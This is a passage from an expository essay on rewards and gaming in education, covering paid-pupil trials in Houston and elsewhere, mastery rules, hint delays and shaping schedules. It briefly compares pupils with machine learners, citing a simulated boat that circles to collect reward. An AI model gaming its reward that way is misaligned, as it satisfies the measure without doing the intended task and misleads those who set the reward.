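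The builder and the teacher each decide once how to divide their effort, so the model has no reward loops. It explains why people shift effort towards whatever the overseer measures. It also depends on people being willing to do some work for a fixed wage, unlike the learner in the five-cell corridor.

### Pupils who mastered more and scored no higher

*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) reports a test of this theory on pupils in 50 Houston schools. In half of the schools, fifth-graders earned $2 for each maths objective they mastered, as shown by a computer test at school. Their parents earned another $2 per objective and $20 for each meeting with a teacher, and teachers could earn bonuses too.

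The pupils mastered more objectives than those in the other schools, by 1.09 standard deviations. Their scores on the state maths test rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, and their reading scores fell by the same amount. These averages combine very different results for pupils who had done well on earlier tests and those who had not.

| Effect of the payments | Higher-achieving pupils | Lower-achieving pupils |
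|---|---|---|
| Maths objectives mastered | +1.66 | +0.69 |
| State maths test | +0.23 | No difference |
| State reading test | No difference | −0.165 |
| Maths, a year after payments ended | Still positive | −0.22 |
| Reading, a year after payments ended | No difference | −0.17 |

The lower-achieving pupils are the clearest case in these trials of visible progress without better test results. They completed many more of the rewarded objectives but did no better on the maths test and did worse in reading. The results don't show why. The pupils may have chosen easy objectives, forgotten what they had learned or mastered skills that the state test didn't cover.

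The trials in India and Houston both paid pupils for mastering maths exercises on a computer, but their results differed sharply. Hirshleifer's test in India covered the same exercises, while the Houston trial used a state test of the whole subject. The payments, ages and schools also differed, but a large gain on the rewarded exercises clearly doesn't guarantee a large gain on a broader test.

Fryer and colleagues think the lasting damage came from what pupils learned about themselves. A pupil who works hard for the first time and still does badly may conclude that effort is pointless. As evidence, they compared pupils in the paid schools whose maths scores were lower than their work on the objectives would predict with those whose scores were higher. A year later, the first group scored 0.75 standard deviations below the second. But this comparison isn't randomised. Pupils who get less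 out of the same amount of work may find maths harder, and so would do worse the next year whatever they believed.

Paying pupils for several inputs at once avoided the loss in reading. Fryer and colleagues also analysed the Washington scheme, which covered inputs including attendance, behaviour and homework. They report gains in both maths and reading. A scheme that doesn't favour one subject gives pupils less reason to neglect another.

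### Making mastery harder to fake

Many tutors already count an answer towards mastery only if the student gets it right on the first try, without a hint. How easily a student can still pass by guessing depends on how strict the mastery rule is. If the rule is three correct answers in a row, a student guessing at random between four options will reach "mastery" after 84 problems on average. If it is eight out of ten, as in India, the same student has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of passing on any given set of ten. The Indian exercises also required typed answers and changed the numbers each time, which makes guessing and copying even harder.

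Even under strict rules, a patient student can reach the next lesson without learning anything. Baker and colleagues note that a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, so a student can reuse answers. Teachers also move students on to stop them falling too far behind. Stricter rules don't help students who are stuck, either. Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning* recommends that designers provide another form of teaching for these students, since more of the same problems don't help many learners.

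### Redesigning the hints

Designers first dealt with students who asked for answers straight away by breaking help into several levels, with the answer at the end. Students then clicked through the levels, so designers added a delay before each one or removed the final answer. Suppose a student needs a minute to solve a step and five seconds to click through four hints. A ten-second delay before each hint raises the clicking time to 45 seconds, which makes clicking far less attractive. But a student who needs the hints and reads them must also sit through the same delays.

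A later trial in the southeastern United States shows this drawback. Some seventh-graders got hints and feedback while they worked on algebra problems, and others got them only after finishing the whole set. For students with an average tendency to game, the delay lowered later test scores by about 0.10 standard deviations. The loss was smaller for students more prone to gaming, and only the most persistent gamers, about 5 per cent of students, may have benefited, though the evidence for this is uncertain. Holding back hints only from students who are gaming at that moment would probably work better than holding them back from the whole class.

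Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog, looked unhappy when a student gamed the system and gave extra exercises on whatever the student had skipped. The Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* reports that this kind of response halved the frequency of gaming. But Rodrigo and Beck found that Scooter had no effect on wheel-spinning, which makes sense if those students lacked knowledge that the extra exercises didn't teach.

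Baker and colleagues also suggested an "effort meter", which would show teachers when a student was gaming the system and could count towards grades. They recognized that students might learn to behave in ways the software would count as trying. A student who knew that the meter detected rapid clicks could wait ten seconds between clicks.

### How fast to raise the standard

Under Skinner's rule for raising the standard, the trainer judges how fast to raise it. An experiment published in 2025 tested different paces with 54 people. Each person had to find a hidden circle on a blank computer screen by clicking. A pleasant tone rewarded any click within a certain distance of the circle, and that distance shrank until only clicks inside the circle earned the tone.

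The distance shrank in one of three ways: at a steady rate, quickly at first and then more slowly (a concave-up curve), or slowly at first and then more quickly (a concave-down curve). People learned best with the concave-up schedule, next best with the steady one and worst with the concave-down one, as an earlier computer model had predicted.

One possible reason is that a concave-up schedule can keep every step equally hard. Suppose the distance has to shrink from 400 pixels to 50 in three steps. A concave-up schedule could halve it each time, to 200, 100 and 50. Each new area is a quarter of the last, so a person who clicks at random within the old area always has a 25 per cent chance of earning the next tone. With equal steps, the distances would be 283, 167 and 50, and the chances would be about 50, 35 and 9 per cent. The last step would be by far the hardest, and a concave-down schedule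 would make it harder still.

Learners did the task on one screen, for a reward that cost nothing, and could try again in a second. The researchers want trials with health behaviours, such as exercise, before relying on the result. Learning to read also has no single distance that a teacher can shrink. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened to Fauna the sheep, who stopped making progress when her trainer asked for too large a step near the end.

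None of the payment trials withdrew rewards gradually in this way. The American ones paid pupils for a school year and then stopped. A year after the payments in Dallas ended, Fryer found that about half of the reading gain remained, though that could have been chance. Houston's lower-achieving pupils ended up worse off than if nobody had paid them. Gradual withdrawal might have helped, but these trials didn't test it.

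### What pupils bring with them

Fryer's surveys in Dallas, New York and Chicago found little sign that paying pupils destroys their own interest in learning, which is a common worry. The average change in interest was −0.02 standard deviations. This is a weak test, because many pupils in New York and Chicago didn't return the surveys and the payments had little effect on anything else. Still, pupils have an interest of their own that they could lose, such as wanting to find out how a book ends, and this matters when comparing them with machines.

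Pupils also get tired and bored. Repeating a task means more work for them, so the most tempting shortcut is usually the one that ends the lesson soonest. That may be why gaming the system is common in studies of students, while endless repetition for reward is rare. Someone who borrows a remedy from machine learning could easily aim it at the wrong problem. For instance, a small penalty for every minute may stop a simulated boat from circling, but it would encourage a pupil to click through the hints even faster.

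Finally, a teacher can tell pupils what the reward is for and how to earn it. If Fryer is right that New York's pupils didn't know how to raise their scores, lessons in how to study might have made paying for results more effective. Hirshleifer's staff did something similar at the start of the Indian trial, explaining to every class why it helps to study worked examples. Because the unpaid pupils heard the same explanation, it can't account for the gap between the groups, but the payments might have been less effective without it.
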